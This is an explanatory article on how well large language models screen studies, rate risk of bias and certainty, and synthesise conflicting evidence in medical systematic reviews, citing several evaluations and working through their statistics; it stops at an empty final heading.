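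Screening performance seems to depend more on the review than on the model. Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026), in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, compared eight new models with seven older ones. The average Matthews coefficient rose only from 0.347 to 0.365, and results differed more between reviews than between models. Cochrane reviews, which are often used for testing, may also be unusually easy to screen because their methods are more standardised than most. Godhwani and Benrimoh (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER*, used two non-Cochrane reviews. Several models found most of the eligible studies in the smaller review, but most models struggled to do so in the larger one, which had 71 eligible studies among 7,741 abstracts. The models' stated confidence was also a poor guide to whether a decision was right, so a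 reviewer could not safely check only the low-confidence decisions.

Models screen studies better when given clear instructions. *SciLitBench* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) tested 22 models on a review of research about automating reviews. Telling a model to reason about both the inclusion and the exclusion criteria raised its score, on a measure that favours sensitivity over precision, by 28.8% compared with a generic question. Letting several models vote improved results further, and one combination kept every eligible paper in the test set while cutting the human workload by about 90%.

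The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because Zabaleta and Lin chose that combination for its score on a test set that contained at most 52 eligible papers. They then ran it on 40,981 more records. It kept 4,165, of which 1,767 were eligible, and rejected 36,816. In a random sample of 500 rejected records, they found two eligible papers. At that rate, the combination missed about 147 eligible papers, so its sensitivity was about 92%. With only two misses in the sample, the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 77% to 99%.

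Pietrancosta and colleagues found that GPT-5 Pro kept 80% of the eligible studies when screening abstracts but only 46% when screening full texts. They gave the model the original reviewers' results at the start of each step, so its mistakes in one step could not carry over to the next. If a system ran all three steps in a row and the losses were independent, it would keep roughly 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.46 = 31% of the eligible studies. Pietrancosta and colleagues acknowledge that the original reviewers also made mistakes, so the model may have been right to exclude some of these studies.

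### otto-SR

The best-known evidence that AI can screen better than people comes from otto-SR, a system developed by a team led by Christian Cao, a medical student at the University of Toronto. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* describes a test on 32,357 records from five reviews. otto-SR kept 96.7% of the eligible studies, while graduate-level researchers kept 81.7%. otto-SR correctly rejected 97.9% of the ineligible records, and the researchers rejected 98.1%. The test counted a study as eligible if it was on the original reviewers' final list, so these percentages measure agreement with those reviewers.

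The team also used otto-SR to reproduce and update the 12 reviews in one issue of the Cochrane Library, with 146,276 records in all. In the median review, it wrongly excluded no studies. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, and two people checked every discrepancy. With the new data, results in two reviews became statistically significant and a result in one lost significance. According to an early version of the paper, quoted by the library news site infoDOCKET (2025), the work took two days, compared with about 12 work-years by conventional methods.

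An update can include studies published after the original review, so the original authors did not necessarily overlook all 50 extra studies. The early version estimated that they had probably missed a median of two per review.

Justin Clark, who led the review of 19 studies, was excited by otto-SR until he read the paper closely. Price (2025), in *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews*, relays from *Nature* his objection that otto-SR did only two of the big tasks in a review and did not design the review, search for studies, judge their risk of bias, analyse the data or write up the results. The team has since added risk of bias, but the objection about searching still matters because the sensitivity of 96.7% applies only to records that someone else's search had already found. Outsiders have had little chance to check that figure, since the developers had not released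 the system to the public as of 2026, according to *Otto-SR*, a UBC Wiki page for health librarians.

### Found and then left out

MetaSyn separates studies that a system never found from studies that it found but left out. On 86 test reviews, the best retriever placed 91.7% of the eligible articles in its top 200 results, which held on average about 17 eligible articles and 183 others. Three LLMs then each wrote a report from those 200 abstracts, with the eligibility criteria in the prompt. The reports listed only 48.4% to 51.2% of the eligible articles.

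Xie and colleagues tested whether better searching would lead GPT-5.4 to include more of the eligible articles. Moving every eligible article to the top of the list raised the share it included only from 48.4% to 48.6%. When they gave it only the eligible articles and set no limit on the length of its list, it still listed just 48.0%. A version that screened each article before writing found 79.3% of the eligible articles but rejected about half of those, ending with 39.3%. Two research agents that searched repeatedly listed 30.3% and 27.2%, though better retrieval raised the first agent's share to 48.8%.

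These figures rest on an answer key that covers only the articles the team could match in PubMed, about two thirds of the titles listed in the test reviews. A study also counts as included only if the report lists or cites it, so a model might have used others without naming them. But a reader cannot tell such a study from one that the model did not use.

### When early results steer the search

The agents in MetaSyn are of a type often called deep research agents, which search in several rounds, read what they find and write a long report with citations. What they read in one round affects the next. If the first article favours a treatment, the agent may word its next query in similar terms, open more favourable articles and stop before it reaches the unfavourable ones. Every citation in the report can then be accurate even though the selection is one-sided.

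Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, devised a way to audit this. They fix a pool of documents in advance and score each from −1 to 1 by which side of the question it supports. An agent then reads only part of the pool. Their method, Causal Evidence Selection Correction (CESS), uses that part to estimate the average score of the whole pool, giving extra weight to documents the agent was unlikely to choose.

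For example, suppose five documents support a treatment (+1) and five oppose it (−1), so the target, the average score of all ten, is 0. The agent reads one document, with an 18% chance of choosing each supporting document and a 2% chance of choosing each opposing one. Over many searches, the average score of what it reads is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The correction divides each document's score by the total number of documents times the chance of choosing that document. A supporting document then counts as 1/(10 × 0.18) = 0.56 and an opposing one as −1/(10 × 0.02) = −5. The average becomes 0.9 × 0.56 − 0.1 × 5, which is 0 apart from rounding.

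The correction is right on average but useless for a single search, which gives either 0.56 or −5. CESS therefore starts with a prediction of every document's score and corrects only the errors in the predictions:

estimate = P + λ × (1/K) × sum of [(Y − M) / (N × p × s)]

Here P is the average prediction for the pool, K the maximum number of rounds and N the number of documents. For each document the agent reads, Y is the actual score, M the predicted score, p the chance of choosing it and s the chance that the search would reach the round in which it is read. The factor λ, about 0.5 in the main experiments, applies only part of the correction to keep the estimate from varying too much.

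On 200 medical review questions, CESS reduced the average error by 9.2% compared with simply averaging the documents the agent had read. Xiao and colleagues also presented the same documents with either the supporting or the opposing ones first, and CESS reduced the effect of this order on the estimate by 39.4%. With a publicly available agent and 36 questions from a dataset of debated claims, CESS reduced the error by 60.1% and the order effect by 87.2%. Most of the 60.1% reduction came from the predictions, which had an average error of 0.240 without any reading, compared with 0.229 for CESS and 0.573 for the simple average of the documents.

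The method needs a fixed pool and a record of the agent's probabilities, which outsiders auditing a commercial chatbot are unlikely to have. It also corrects the direction of the evidence but not its strength, because the target gives every document equal weight. In the medical questions, a score reflects how likely a study is to have found a significant increase or decrease. Three small trials with a clear benefit and one large trial with none would average 0.75 in favour of the treatment, so a perfect correction would recover something close to a vote count. Xiao and colleagues note that an auditor could use quality weights instead, if the weights are set in advance.

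### How far to trust the figures

*Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues) examined 229 studies of LLMs in systematic reviewing, covering 440 tasks. For all but one of the tasks (99.8%), the studies did not report locking the test data before adjusting the prompts.

Testing several prompts on the same studies and reporting only the best score can inflate the result considerably. Suppose ten prompts each have a true sensitivity of 85%, and a researcher tries them all on the same 40 eligible studies. If the prompts make independent errors, the best score will be about 93% on average, purely by luck. Prompts for the same model tend to make similar errors, so the real inflation is usually smaller. Using published reviews as the answer key causes another problem, because the model's training data may contain their lists of included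 studies.

Some researchers may have locked their data without saying so, but readers can't tell which ones did. On a scale from 0 to 1, the studies averaged 0.12 for reporting their protocol and 0.30 for reporting model details. Researchers claimed that LLMs were ready for practical use in 47.5% of the tasks, nearly always with qualifications.

Practical tests are also scarce. *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis*, by Harasgama, Pearce and colleagues, found 222 articles evaluating such tools, but only nine reported effects on time or workload. Cochrane has selected two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, for a more rigorous comparison. According to slides published by the US National Academies, the study will randomly allocate tools across 10 to 15 review updates and compare conventional, partly automated and fully automated work.

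Tuning a system on the test data, or exposing it to that data during training, makes it look better than it is. High sensitivities are therefore best treated as optimistic until someone reproduces them on new reviews. These problems can't explain MetaSyn's low figures.

### Counting studies and weighing them

A sensitivity figure counts every eligible study equally, so it does not show how much of the evidence a search has kept. An alternative is recall by weight, the combined meta-analytic weight of the studies found divided by the weight of all the eligible ones. With the three small trials and one large trial from the earlier example, the two measures can differ enormously:

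| Trial missed | Recall by count | Recall by weight (fixed effect) | Recall by weight (random effects) | Pooled risk ratio (fixed effect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.95 (0.86 to 1.04) |
| One small trial | 75% | 96% | 79% | 0.96 (0.88 to 1.06) |
| The large trial | 75% | 11% | 64% | 0.61 (0.46 to 0.80) |

A system that misses a small trial reaches almost the same answer as one that finds every trial, but a system that misses the large trial reports a statistically significant 39% cut in risk. A benchmark that counts studies would give both systems the same score. MetaSyn's figure of about 50% could likewise mean that half the evidence is missing, nearly all of it, or very little.

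Evaluators can calculate recall by weight only when they know the full set of studies, and a system can score well by finding a large but badly biased study. Counting only studies at low risk of bias would help with the second problem. The otto-SR team compared old and new pooled results, which is a more direct test because it shows whether the studies gained or lost changed the answer.

Human searches miss studies too, and LLMs can cheaply read records that people would otherwise leave unread. In *Using large language models to directly screen electronic databases as an alternative*, Tran, Grana Possamai and colleagues (2025) took all 6,377 records with the keyword "diabetes" that PubMed listed for one month and asked a small LLM, GPT-4o-mini, to pick out the randomised trials. It kept 1,080 records for people to check, including all 210 trials. Cochrane's standard keyword filter kept 2,197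 records and missed one trial, whose title and abstract used the abbreviation "RCT" but no word beginning with "random". At the price Tran and colleagues paid, reading all 179,000 records that PubMed added that month would cost about $91. The LLM added information about study design that a relevance ranking lacks, although recognising a randomised trial is easier than applying a full set of entry criteria.

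The one trial recovered in that test was about the effect of "natural reduced water" on cognition in older adults, so finding it was of little medical value. The changed results in three of otto-SR's 12 Cochrane reviews are better evidence that wider searching and screening can matter, though corrections to the extracted data may explain part of the change. Reviews might also gain from including studies in languages the reviewers can't read. Foster gives the example of acupuncture for nausea caused by chemotherapy, where much of the research comes from China and her students can't read it.

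## Rating the quality of studies and the certainty of evidence

Once a review team has selected its studies, it must decide how far to trust each one, and then how far to trust the evidence as a whole. If an AI system misjudges whether a trial is sound, careful wording later will not correct the mistake.

### What a model has to rate

Reviewers can judge randomised trials with RoB 2, the second version of Cochrane's risk-of-bias tool. It covers five domains: the randomisation process, departures from the intended treatment, missing outcome data, the measurement of the outcome, and the selection of the result to report. *ROBOTO2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) lists the tool's 22 signalling questions, such as whether participants knew which treatment they were getting. Reviewers answer each question with yes, probably yes, probably no, no or no information. A flowchart turns the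 answers into a rating for each domain: low risk, some concerns or high risk. One high-risk domain makes the whole trial high risk.

ROBINS-I, the tool for non-randomised studies, is used to judge how far a study falls short of a well-run trial of the same question. It replaces the randomisation domain with three others (confounding, the selection of participants and the classification of treatments). Its ratings are low, moderate, serious and critical.

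The program ROBOTO2 puts the RoB 2 questions to an LLM one at a time. It splits the trial report into paragraphs and picks the three that best match the question. The LLM receives those paragraphs, the question, the five permitted answers and guidance on when to choose each. For example, when asked whether assignment was random, the LLM should answer "yes" for coin tossing or computer-generated numbers, "no" for assignment by date of birth, and "no information" if the report only states that the trial was randomised. It may also answer "probably yes" for a large trial by an experienced team in a journal with tight word limits. Ordinary code then applies the flowchart. Most other researchers upload the paper and ask for all the ratings in one prompt.

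### Measuring agreement

Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, gave ChatGPT-4o the methods sections of 75 trials, each from a different Cochrane review, and compared its overall ratings with the reviewers'. The reviews used the older tool, RoB 1, which has seven domains and rates each as low, unclear or high risk. The results were as follows:

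| | ChatGPT: low | ChatGPT: unclear | ChatGPT: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers: low | 7 | 5 | 0 | 12 |
| Reviewers: unclear | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Reviewers: high | 12 | 13 | 28 | 53 |
| Total | 24 | 21 | 30 | 75 |

ChatGPT and the reviewers agreed on 7 + 3 + 28 = 38 trials, or 50.7%. Some of that is luck. If two raters handed out labels at random in the proportions shown, both would say "high" in 53/75 × 30/75 = 28.3% of cases. They would both say "low" in 5.1% and "unclear" in 3.7%, so they would agree 37.1% of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa removes this chance agreement:

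κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ = (0.507 − 0.371) / (1 − 0.371) = 0.22, so ChatGPT's agreement with the reviewers was about a fifth of the way from chance to perfect. Agreement was higher on the randomisation process alone (78.7%, κ = 0.54), which methods sections usually describe. ChatGPT was at a disadvantage on matters such as missing data because the reviewers could read the whole report and the trial protocol.

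Rose and colleagues compare the 50.7% with a range of 16% to 81% for agreement between human reviewers. The lower figure is probably a kappa misreported as a percentage. One of the two studies they cite for the range, by Minozzi and colleagues, found a kappa of 0.16 among experienced reviewers using RoB 2, according to Sahu (2026) in *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment*. A kappa of 0.16 is poor agreement but slightly better than chance, whereas 16% agreement on three labels would usually be worse than chance.

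They also estimate how much work a model could save. If two people rate every trial and a third settles the 19% on which they disagree, the team makes an average of 2.19 assessments per trial. If ChatGPT replaces one of the two and disagrees with the other person on 49% of trials, people make an average of 1.49. But this saving isn't evidence that the ratings are good because, as Rose and colleagues point out, by this calculation ChatGPT would never require more work than a second person, even if it never agreed with people.

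### Claude and RoB 2

*Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 40 trials using the RoB 2 risk-of-bias tool. Twenty trials were assessed for the effect of being assigned to a treatment, and the other 20 for the effect of adhering to it. Claude's overall rating matched Cochrane's in 57.5% of the assignment assessments and 70% of the adherence assessments. Three trained reviewers, who settled their differences by discussion, matched Cochrane in 85% and 100%, respectively.

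The 70% score is really the worse result. Cochrane had rated all 20 adherence trials as high risk, so a program that always printed "high" would have scored 100%. Every error Claude made on these trials was too lenient.

Claude was better at answering the signalling questions than at combining the answers into a rating. It matched the human reviewers on 83.2% of the questions, but it sometimes departed from the flowchart for combining them and tended to choose "some concerns". When Huang and colleagues applied the flowchart to Claude's answers in a spreadsheet, agreement with Cochrane rose from 70% to 90% for adherence and from 57.5% to 62.5% for assignment. This improvement is easy because a computer can follow a flowchart without an LLM. The remaining errors are harder to fix. In one case, Claude correctly extracted the statement that a psychologist had made the randomisation list with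 Excel's random-number function, but then answered that there was no information about randomisation.

Huang and colleagues suggest that 83.2% may equal or exceed human reliability, citing a kappa of 0.16 for human reviewers, but a percentage can't be compared with a kappa. The time saving is clearer, since Claude took 1.9 minutes per trial and the reviewers took 31.5.

### Strict and lenient errors

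In the study by Rose and colleagues, ChatGPT rated the trial more leniently than the reviewers in 30 of their 37 disagreements. The sample partly explains this, because the reviewers had rated 53 of the trials at high risk of bias, which is the worst rating, so ChatGPT could not be too strict on those. Later studies with RoB 2 mostly found that AI ratings were too strict.

*Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) compares three sets of RoB 2 ratings for the same 50 trials, one from the original reviewers, one from the study's own panel, which had not seen the original ratings, and one from OpenAI's o3 model. The panel and the original reviewers gave the same overall rating to 54% of the trials. o3's ratings matched the panel's on 46% and the original reviewers' on 36%. o3 rated 17 trials as having a high risk of bias,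 while the panel rated 11 that way and the original reviewers 6.

o3's strictness would matter less if it had flagged the panel's 11 high-risk trials and a few more. But in the published ratings, the panel gave a high-risk rating to only 5 of the 17 trials that o3 rated high-risk (29%) and to 18% of the rest, so o3's ratings barely separated the trials the panel rated high-risk from the others. The original authors' ratings separated them much better. The panel agreed with 5 of their 6 high-risk ratings (83%) and gave a high-risk rating to 14% of the rest. The numbers are small, but they measure how well a rater separates weak trials from strong ones better than overall agreement does.

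Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger test, *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*. They ran o3, DeepSeek v3, Grok 3 and Gemini Flash 2.0 on 200 trials, half with RoB 1 and half with RoB 2. Kappa was 0.27 to 0.39 for RoB 1 but only 0.06 to 0.13 for RoB 2. They report that trained people typically reach only 0.15 to 0.20 with RoB 2, so the newer tool is hard for people too. When a model rated a trial as high risk, the published reviewers agreed between 31% and 50% of the time. Most of the models gave the majority of trials at least "some concerns", and a cautious label applied that widely does little to separate strong trials from weak ones, whether or not the trials deserve it.

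*Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* lists similar earlier results. ChatGPT-4 had a kappa of 0.16 on 157 trials, and ChatGPT-4o had kappas of 0.24 on 100 trials and 0.43 on 61.

Missing information explains some of the strictness. Chintalapati and colleagues found that the strongest models chose "no information" too often, even when the answer was in the report. When a report does leave out details, human reviewers often fill the gaps from experience. Huang and colleagues quote a Cochrane team that assumed proper concealment because the investigators were experienced and had probably cut the details to save words. A model that doesn't make this assumption will disagree with the reviewers, but the reviewers aren't obviously right.

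If a model matches the reviewers on each domain 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it matches them on all five domains in 0.9⁵ = 59% of trials, though some of the others will get the same overall rating by chance. One high-risk domain makes the whole trial high risk, so a little excess caution on each question can lead to many more high-risk ratings. Of 276 trials in children, ROBOTO2 on its own rated 101 as high risk, while the people who checked and corrected its answers rated 47 as high risk.

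| Study | Model and tool | Model–human agreement | Human–human agreement | Model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rose and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o, RoB 1 | 50.7%, κ 0.22 | up to 81% in earlier studies | mostly lenient |
| Huang and colleagues, assignment | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, RoB 2 | 57.5% | 85% | towards "some concerns" |
| Huang and colleagues, adherence | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, RoB 2 | 70% | 100% | all lenient |
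| Gandhi and colleagues | o3, RoB 2 | 36% and 46%, weighted κ 0.14 and 0.23 | 54%, weighted κ 0.36 | mostly strict |
| Nyrhi and colleagues | four models, RoB 2 | κ 0.06 to 0.13 | κ 0.15 to 0.20 in earlier studies | mostly strict |

(Weighted kappa gives part credit for near misses, such as "some concerns" instead of "high".)

LLMs are therefore not generally lenient about bias. Where researchers compared people and models on the same trials, the models agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. The models in the table all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but their agreement with human ratings can't rise very far while those ratings conflict. In the study by Gandhi and colleagues, the two human teams agreed on 54% of trials. A model could at best match both teams on those trials and one team on the rest, for an average agreement of 77%.

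### Non-randomised studies

Rating non-randomised studies takes more judgment, because reviewers have to consider which confounders matter and whether the investigators dealt with them. In 2026 Wang, Murad and Rajjo had Claude, Gemini and GPT each rate 171 such studies twice using ROBINS-I. They included only studies on which two human teams had given the same domain ratings, and compared a model with the humans only where its two runs agreed. Both choices should make the task easier by removing doubtful cases.

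Even so, Gemini's overall ratings matched the humans' in only 40.0% of studies, and GPT's in 23.0%. Claude's two runs agreed with each other in 79.5% to 98.0% of studies, depending on the domain, but agreed with the human reviewers in 14.4% to 68.5%. A model can repeat the same wrong rating, so the consistency that developers sometimes advertise doesn't show that its ratings are accurate. The human reviewers' agreement with each other was 100% because of how Wang and colleagues chose the studies, and real teams would disagree more. An earlier study by Hasan and colleagues, cited by Gandhi and colleagues, found 61% agreement between GPT-4 and people using the same tool, so results depend a good deal on the studies and the prompts.

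At least in environmental health, the main difficulty for AI is judging the relevant text rather than finding it. *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health* reports a test in which GPT-5-mini was given text that people had already picked out from 128 observational studies of "forever chemicals". The model matched the agreed human rating 64.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.20, while individual human reviewers matched it 87.5% to 91.4% of the time.

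### Checklists with yes-or-no answers

The best agreement with human appraisals in this field comes from GPT-3.5, one of the oldest models. In *Use of artificial intelligence to support the assessment of the methodological quality*, Marques-Cruz, Pinto and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned it on 300 systematic reviews that people had appraised, then tested it on another 100. It matched the human answers 96.5% of the time, with a mean kappa of 0.90. When it appraised the same reviews 60 times, its answers to 18 of the 27 items never changed.

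The task was much easier than applying RoB 2. The 27 items have yes-or-no answers and concern the methods a review reports, so the model mostly had to check whether something was in the text. A high score from such a tool shows that a review describes its methods well, but not that the reviewers chose the right studies or drew the right conclusion from them.

van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026), in *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, suggest that part of the trouble lies in the checklists. They had five models apply 21 yes-or-no questions to studies that track groups of people over time. Agreement with human experts was high on some questions and as low as about 10% on others, mostly those with vague terms or "if so" clauses. Rewriting these questions improved agreement. The models also often put the studies in nearly the same order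 as the experts did, despite many errors on single items, provided the score used only the questions on which agreement was high. For separating strong studies from weak ones, a correct order is more useful than a correct answer to every question. But this checklist, too, measures how fully a study reports its methods, and a fully reported study can still be badly biased.

### From single studies to a body of evidence

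A GRADE certainty rating covers all the studies of an outcome together, so errors in rating individual trials carry over into it. In the earlier example, three small trials are at high risk of bias and one large trial is at low risk. If the team uses random effects and the 65% threshold with the correct ratings, it reports a risk ratio of 1.00. If a lenient model rates the small trials as low risk, the team has no reason to leave them out and reports a 27% cut in risk, without lowering the certainty for bias. If a strict model rates the large trial as high risk too, the team reports the same 27% cut but with lower certainty.

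Judging the other GRADE concerns, such as inconsistency and imprecision, requires information that no single study contains. In 2021 Šuster and colleagues built a system to rate bodies of evidence automatically. According to Chintalapati and colleagues, it predicted some of the concerns well but others badly because it had too few examples to learn from.

Guyatt, one of GRADE's developers, is working with colleagues on an AI instrument that rates certainty for reviews comparing two treatments. He wrote in January 2026 that no AI tool for this kind of work was yet user-friendly, trustworthy or affordable enough for widespread use. People will still have to specify the question, the source of the baseline risk, the subgroups to examine and the threshold against which to judge certainty. The instrument will also have to give a reason for each key decision so that a person can check it.

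Whether reviewers rate down for imprecision depends on the threshold they choose. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 3 points, with a confidence interval of 1 to 5. If the reviewers want to know whether the drug has any effect, they don't rate down, because the whole interval lies above zero. If they want to know whether it lowers blood pressure by at least 2 points, the smallest change they think patients would care about, they do rate down, because the interval includes smaller effects. Both ratings are right, and the trials can't show which threshold the reviewers should use. A model that isn't told the threshold has to guess, and so would a person. Any test of the finished instrument should compare it with the agreement among trained GRADE raters (about 0.7 in the test by Mustafa and colleagues).

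### Grading from memory

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, Wang and Chen (2025) tested whether models could classify the quality of evidence behind a clinical question. They took 8,533 abstracts of Cochrane reviews and had GPT-4o turn each into a question, an answer and one of five labels for the quality of the evidence. One question was whether adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy improves five-year survival in women with cervical cancer, and its label was "high". GPT-5 gave the right label 38.8% of the time, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini did so 32.1% of the time.

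These are poor scores, but the models saw only the question, without the abstract or any of the studies. Even an oncologist could not have graded the evidence without reading the review. The test therefore shows whether a model can remember or guess a rating, but little about whether it can appraise evidence. The answer key is also imperfect because an LLM wrote it. Wang and Chen checked 100 of the question-and-answer pairs by hand and found that 86% were fully consistent with the source. Raw accuracy also depends on how common each label is. The MedEvidence benchmark in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) reduces this problem by balancing its questions across certainty levels.

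The results still matter for the many people who ask chatbots bare questions like these. GPT-5 was weakest on the 1,054 questions for which the review had found too little evidence to answer yes or no. It recognised 37% of these, and when it answered "no evidence" it was right only 30% of the time. It was also bad at recognising when observational studies and randomised trials had disagreed.

The models did much better with recommendations from the American Heart Association, which grades the evidence behind each one. On a scale of 1 to 5, scores for that evidence averaged 4.1 to 4.2 for recommendations backed by several good trials, about 3.9 for the middle grades, and 3.6 to 3.8 for those resting on limited data or expert opinion. The scores were in the right order but fell within a narrow range. Expert opinion scored only about half a point below the best trial evidence, so a reader would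 learn little from a single score.

Even here, the model may not have judged the evidence. The association words its recommendations by strength ("is recommended", "is reasonable", "may be reasonable"), and strong recommendations tend to rest on better evidence, so a model can rank the evidence roughly correctly from the wording alone.

### Reading evidence strength from a model's activations

*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested whether LLMs contain information about evidence strength that does not appear in their answers. The study used 20,611 short medical claims, each labeled as having high, moderate, low or very low support, and 22 open-weight LLMs, which anyone can download and inspect. The models had between 0.6 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

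As an LLM processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Tayebi Arasteh fed each claim to each model, saved the activations at the end of the claim, and trained a linear classifier to predict the label from them. The classifier multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so it can find only fairly simple patterns. Tayebi Arasteh used 14,425 claims for training, 3,093 to choose the best layer, and the remaining 3,093 for testing.

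The median AUROC was 71.8, where guessing would give 50. AUROC here is the percentage of the time that the classifier scores a random claim with a given label higher than a random claim without it, averaged over the four labels. Tayebi Arasteh then prompted the models to give the grade in words. Sixteen of the 22 gave usable answers, with a median accuracy of 22.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The classifiers reached 47.1% on the same claims. Showing the models eight graded examples first did not help (21.8%). Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models carry an ordered signal of evidence strength that their answers do not reflect.

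The gap in accuracy exaggerates the difference between the classifiers and the models, because the classifiers had learned from thousands of examples how common each label was and the models had no access to this information. Of the 3,093 test claims, 1,501 had the label "low", so a program that always answered "low" would score 48.5% and beat the typical classifier. Rank correlation is a fairer comparison because it ignores how common the labels are. The median correlation with the labels was 0.34 for the classifiers' scores and −0.03 for the models' stated grades, so a difference remains.

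But most of the labels show how a trial ranks against others on a program's estimate of bias, rather than how certain the evidence is in GRADE's sense. Trialstreamer, a database of trial reports, supplied 19,870 of the claims (96%). Its software estimates the probability that a trial has a low risk of bias. Tayebi Arasteh labelled the top quarter of these trials "moderate", the middle half "low" and the bottom quarter "very low".

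The models also had to grade each claim without seeing the study behind it. One claim labelled "very low" reads "Polished surfaces showed insignificantly higher surface roughness than glazed surfaces". Nobody could tell from this sentence how the investigators assigned the samples or how many they lost. Human experts would probably have scored near chance too, but the evaluation did not include any.

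Of the 513 claims labelled "high", 395 describe medical practices that later trials overturned, and the label reflects the practice's reputation before the reversal. Yet the paper's example, about lockable boxes for storing pesticides in Sri Lanka, summarises the later trial and reports that the boxes did not prevent poisonings. These texts have a median length of 130 words, compared with 22 for the Trialstreamer claims, so a classifier could recognise them by length alone. When Tayebi Arasteh trained and tested the classifiers within a single source, the median AUROC fell to 59.9.

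Tayebi Arasteh's own checks also give reason to doubt that the models have a deep understanding of evidence. A simple program using only words and letter sequences reached an AUROC of 78.9, higher than any of the 22 models, and adding the models' activations to it lowered the score. Classifiers trained on two of the grading systems and tested on the third scored 52.0, which is no better than chance. Among the models, the smallest gave the best result, which would be odd if the activations reflected a skill that grows with general ability. Tayebi Arasteh accepts that the signal comes largely from vocabulary.

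The study gives good reason to distrust the grade a small open model assigns when it is given only the claim. It doesn't show that LLMs can tell strong evidence from weak but fail to mention the difference. To show that, researchers would need to use claims whose wording doesn't vary with the grade and give the models the studies behind those claims. The study also left out the leading models of 2026, which are much more capable than the ones it tested.

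Tayebi Arasteh also proposes a classifier that flags weakly supported claims for a person to check. It was trained to separate the two lower grades from the two higher ones and reached a median AUROC of 69.2. Its median accuracy was 70.6%, but 72.9% of the test claims were weak by this definition, so flagging every claim would have been right more often. The score could still help someone decide which claims to check first. Tayebi Arasteh notes that a plain text classifier does about as well, would be cheaper, and would also work on the output of commercial chatbots, whose activations outsiders cannot see. In both cases, nearly all the "weak" claims used for training are findings of trials outside the top quarter of one database, and nobody has yet tested whether the flag helps clinicians.

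## Drawing a conclusion from studies that disagree

A rating of study quality helps readers only if it affects the conclusion. Cochrane reviewers connect the two with explicit weights and rules for rating certainty. An LLM can write a conclusion directly from the text of the studies without showing how much each study counted.

### From several abstracts to one verdict

Usually a program puts the question and the studies, often just their abstracts, into the model's prompt, and the model writes an answer. If the studies are too long to fit, the program supplies them in pieces and the model revises its draft after each one. None of this requires a calculation, though a model can pool results if someone asks it to or gives it statistical software. Otherwise, a study's influence depends on how the model processes the study's wording. A trial of 10,000 patients and a trial of 40 both appear in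 the prompt as an abstract of a few hundred words, with a sentence on whether the result was significant.

The simplest way to combine such sentences is to count them, and some model answers read as if the model did that. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, which describes the MedEvidence benchmark, gives an example. A model was asked whether more people survive when untrained bystanders give continuous chest compressions instead of pausing for rescue breaths. None of the three trials had found a significant difference, so the model answered that there was none. Cochrane's reviewers had pooled the same trials and found better survival with continuous compressions (risk ratio 1.21, 95% interval 1.01 to 1.46).

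The reviewers could get a statistically significant result by pooling trials that were not significant individually. If the three trials had been equally precise and had all found a risk ratio of 1.21, each one's interval would have run from 0.88 to 1.66, which includes 1. Pooling them would have divided the standard error by √3, narrowing the interval just enough to exclude 1.

DeepSeek R1 made a similar mistake about donepezil, a dementia drug that doctors have tried in multiple sclerosis. In one trial, clinicians reported significantly more cognitive improvement with the drug (p = 0.036). A larger trial also favored the drug, but not significantly (p = 0.097). The model called these results conflicting and the effect uncertain, while the reviewers pooled them and found a significant benefit. Two trials that favor the same treatment are stronger evidence together than either is alone. Even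 a crude, equally weighted combination of the two p-values gives about 0.008.

A model's written reasoning may not fully reflect how it reached its answer, so these examples show only that the answers resemble vote counting.

### One trial with two votes

A large trial often produces several papers, such as a main report, a subgroup analysis and a longer follow-up. A model can treat these as separate studies and count the same trial more than once, whereas vote counting at least gives each trial one vote.

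*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.5 mistakes a later analysis of a trial for independent corroboration. In one case, on the migraine-prevention drug erenumab, the model first saw the main report of a trial called STRIVE. It then saw either a later analysis of STRIVE or the report of a separate trial called ARISE, and had to state whether this second paper was independent corroboration. When the second paper was the STRIVE analysis, the model wrongly said it was in all five attempts. Yet when a separate request showed it both papers and asked which came from an independent trial, it picked correctly in all ten attempts. GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern with an asthma drug and a kidney drug.

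Counting a trial twice doubles its weight and divides its standard error by √2. For example, a hypothetical trial with a risk ratio of 0.80 and a confidence interval of 0.62 to 1.03 would appear to have an interval of 0.67 to 0.96, making an inconclusive result look significant.

The evidence is thin, because the basic comparison covers only three drugs and the repeated attempts show only that the model is consistent. Krishna and colleagues also scored a yes-or-no field in the model's output, so the mistake might not always change the final conclusion. When they told GPT-5.5 to group papers by trial, the error fell from four attempts in five to none in each of two further cases, and the model still gave credit to the independent trials. Smaller models gave mixed results.

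### The same studies, a different answer

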